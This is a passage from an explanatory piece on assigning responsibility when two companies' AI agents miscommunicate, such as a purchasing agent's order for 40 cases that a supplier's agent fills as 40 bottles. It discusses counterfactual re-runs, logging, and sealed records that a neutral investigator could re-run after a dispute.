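| Agents meet on the open internet | None, or voluntary standards | Only their own agents |

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent writes to a supplier's sales agent, "Send 40, as before." The previous order was for 40 cases, but the supplier's agent has no record of it and sends 40 bottles. Each company can truthfully report that its own agent did nothing strange, because the shop's log shows a request that was clear given the earlier order, and the supplier's log shows a reasonable reading of the message.

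The supplier could give its agent the same message 100 times with the earlier order and 100 times without it. If the agent sends cases in 95 of the first group and 20 of the second, the missing record made a difference. But the shop would have to trust that the supplier had used the same model and settings and had reported every run.

The companies would also disagree about which change to test. The shop would want to give the supplier's agent the earlier order, while the supplier would want to add the word "cases" to the message. Either change might have prevented the mistake, so the companies could not use the experiments to decide who should pay. The contract or the platform's rules would have to specify which side must confirm the units.

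Reid and colleagues treat identity, logging and shared records as foundations for other safeguards. The E-mini market already had all three, since one exchange recorded every trade with an account number and a time, and a regulator could obtain the data. But these records did not include the traders' programs. A platform for AI agents could require each organisation to deposit a sealed copy of its agent's instructions, inputs and model version. After a dispute, a neutral investigator could re-run both sides of the interaction without showing either organisation the other's instructions.
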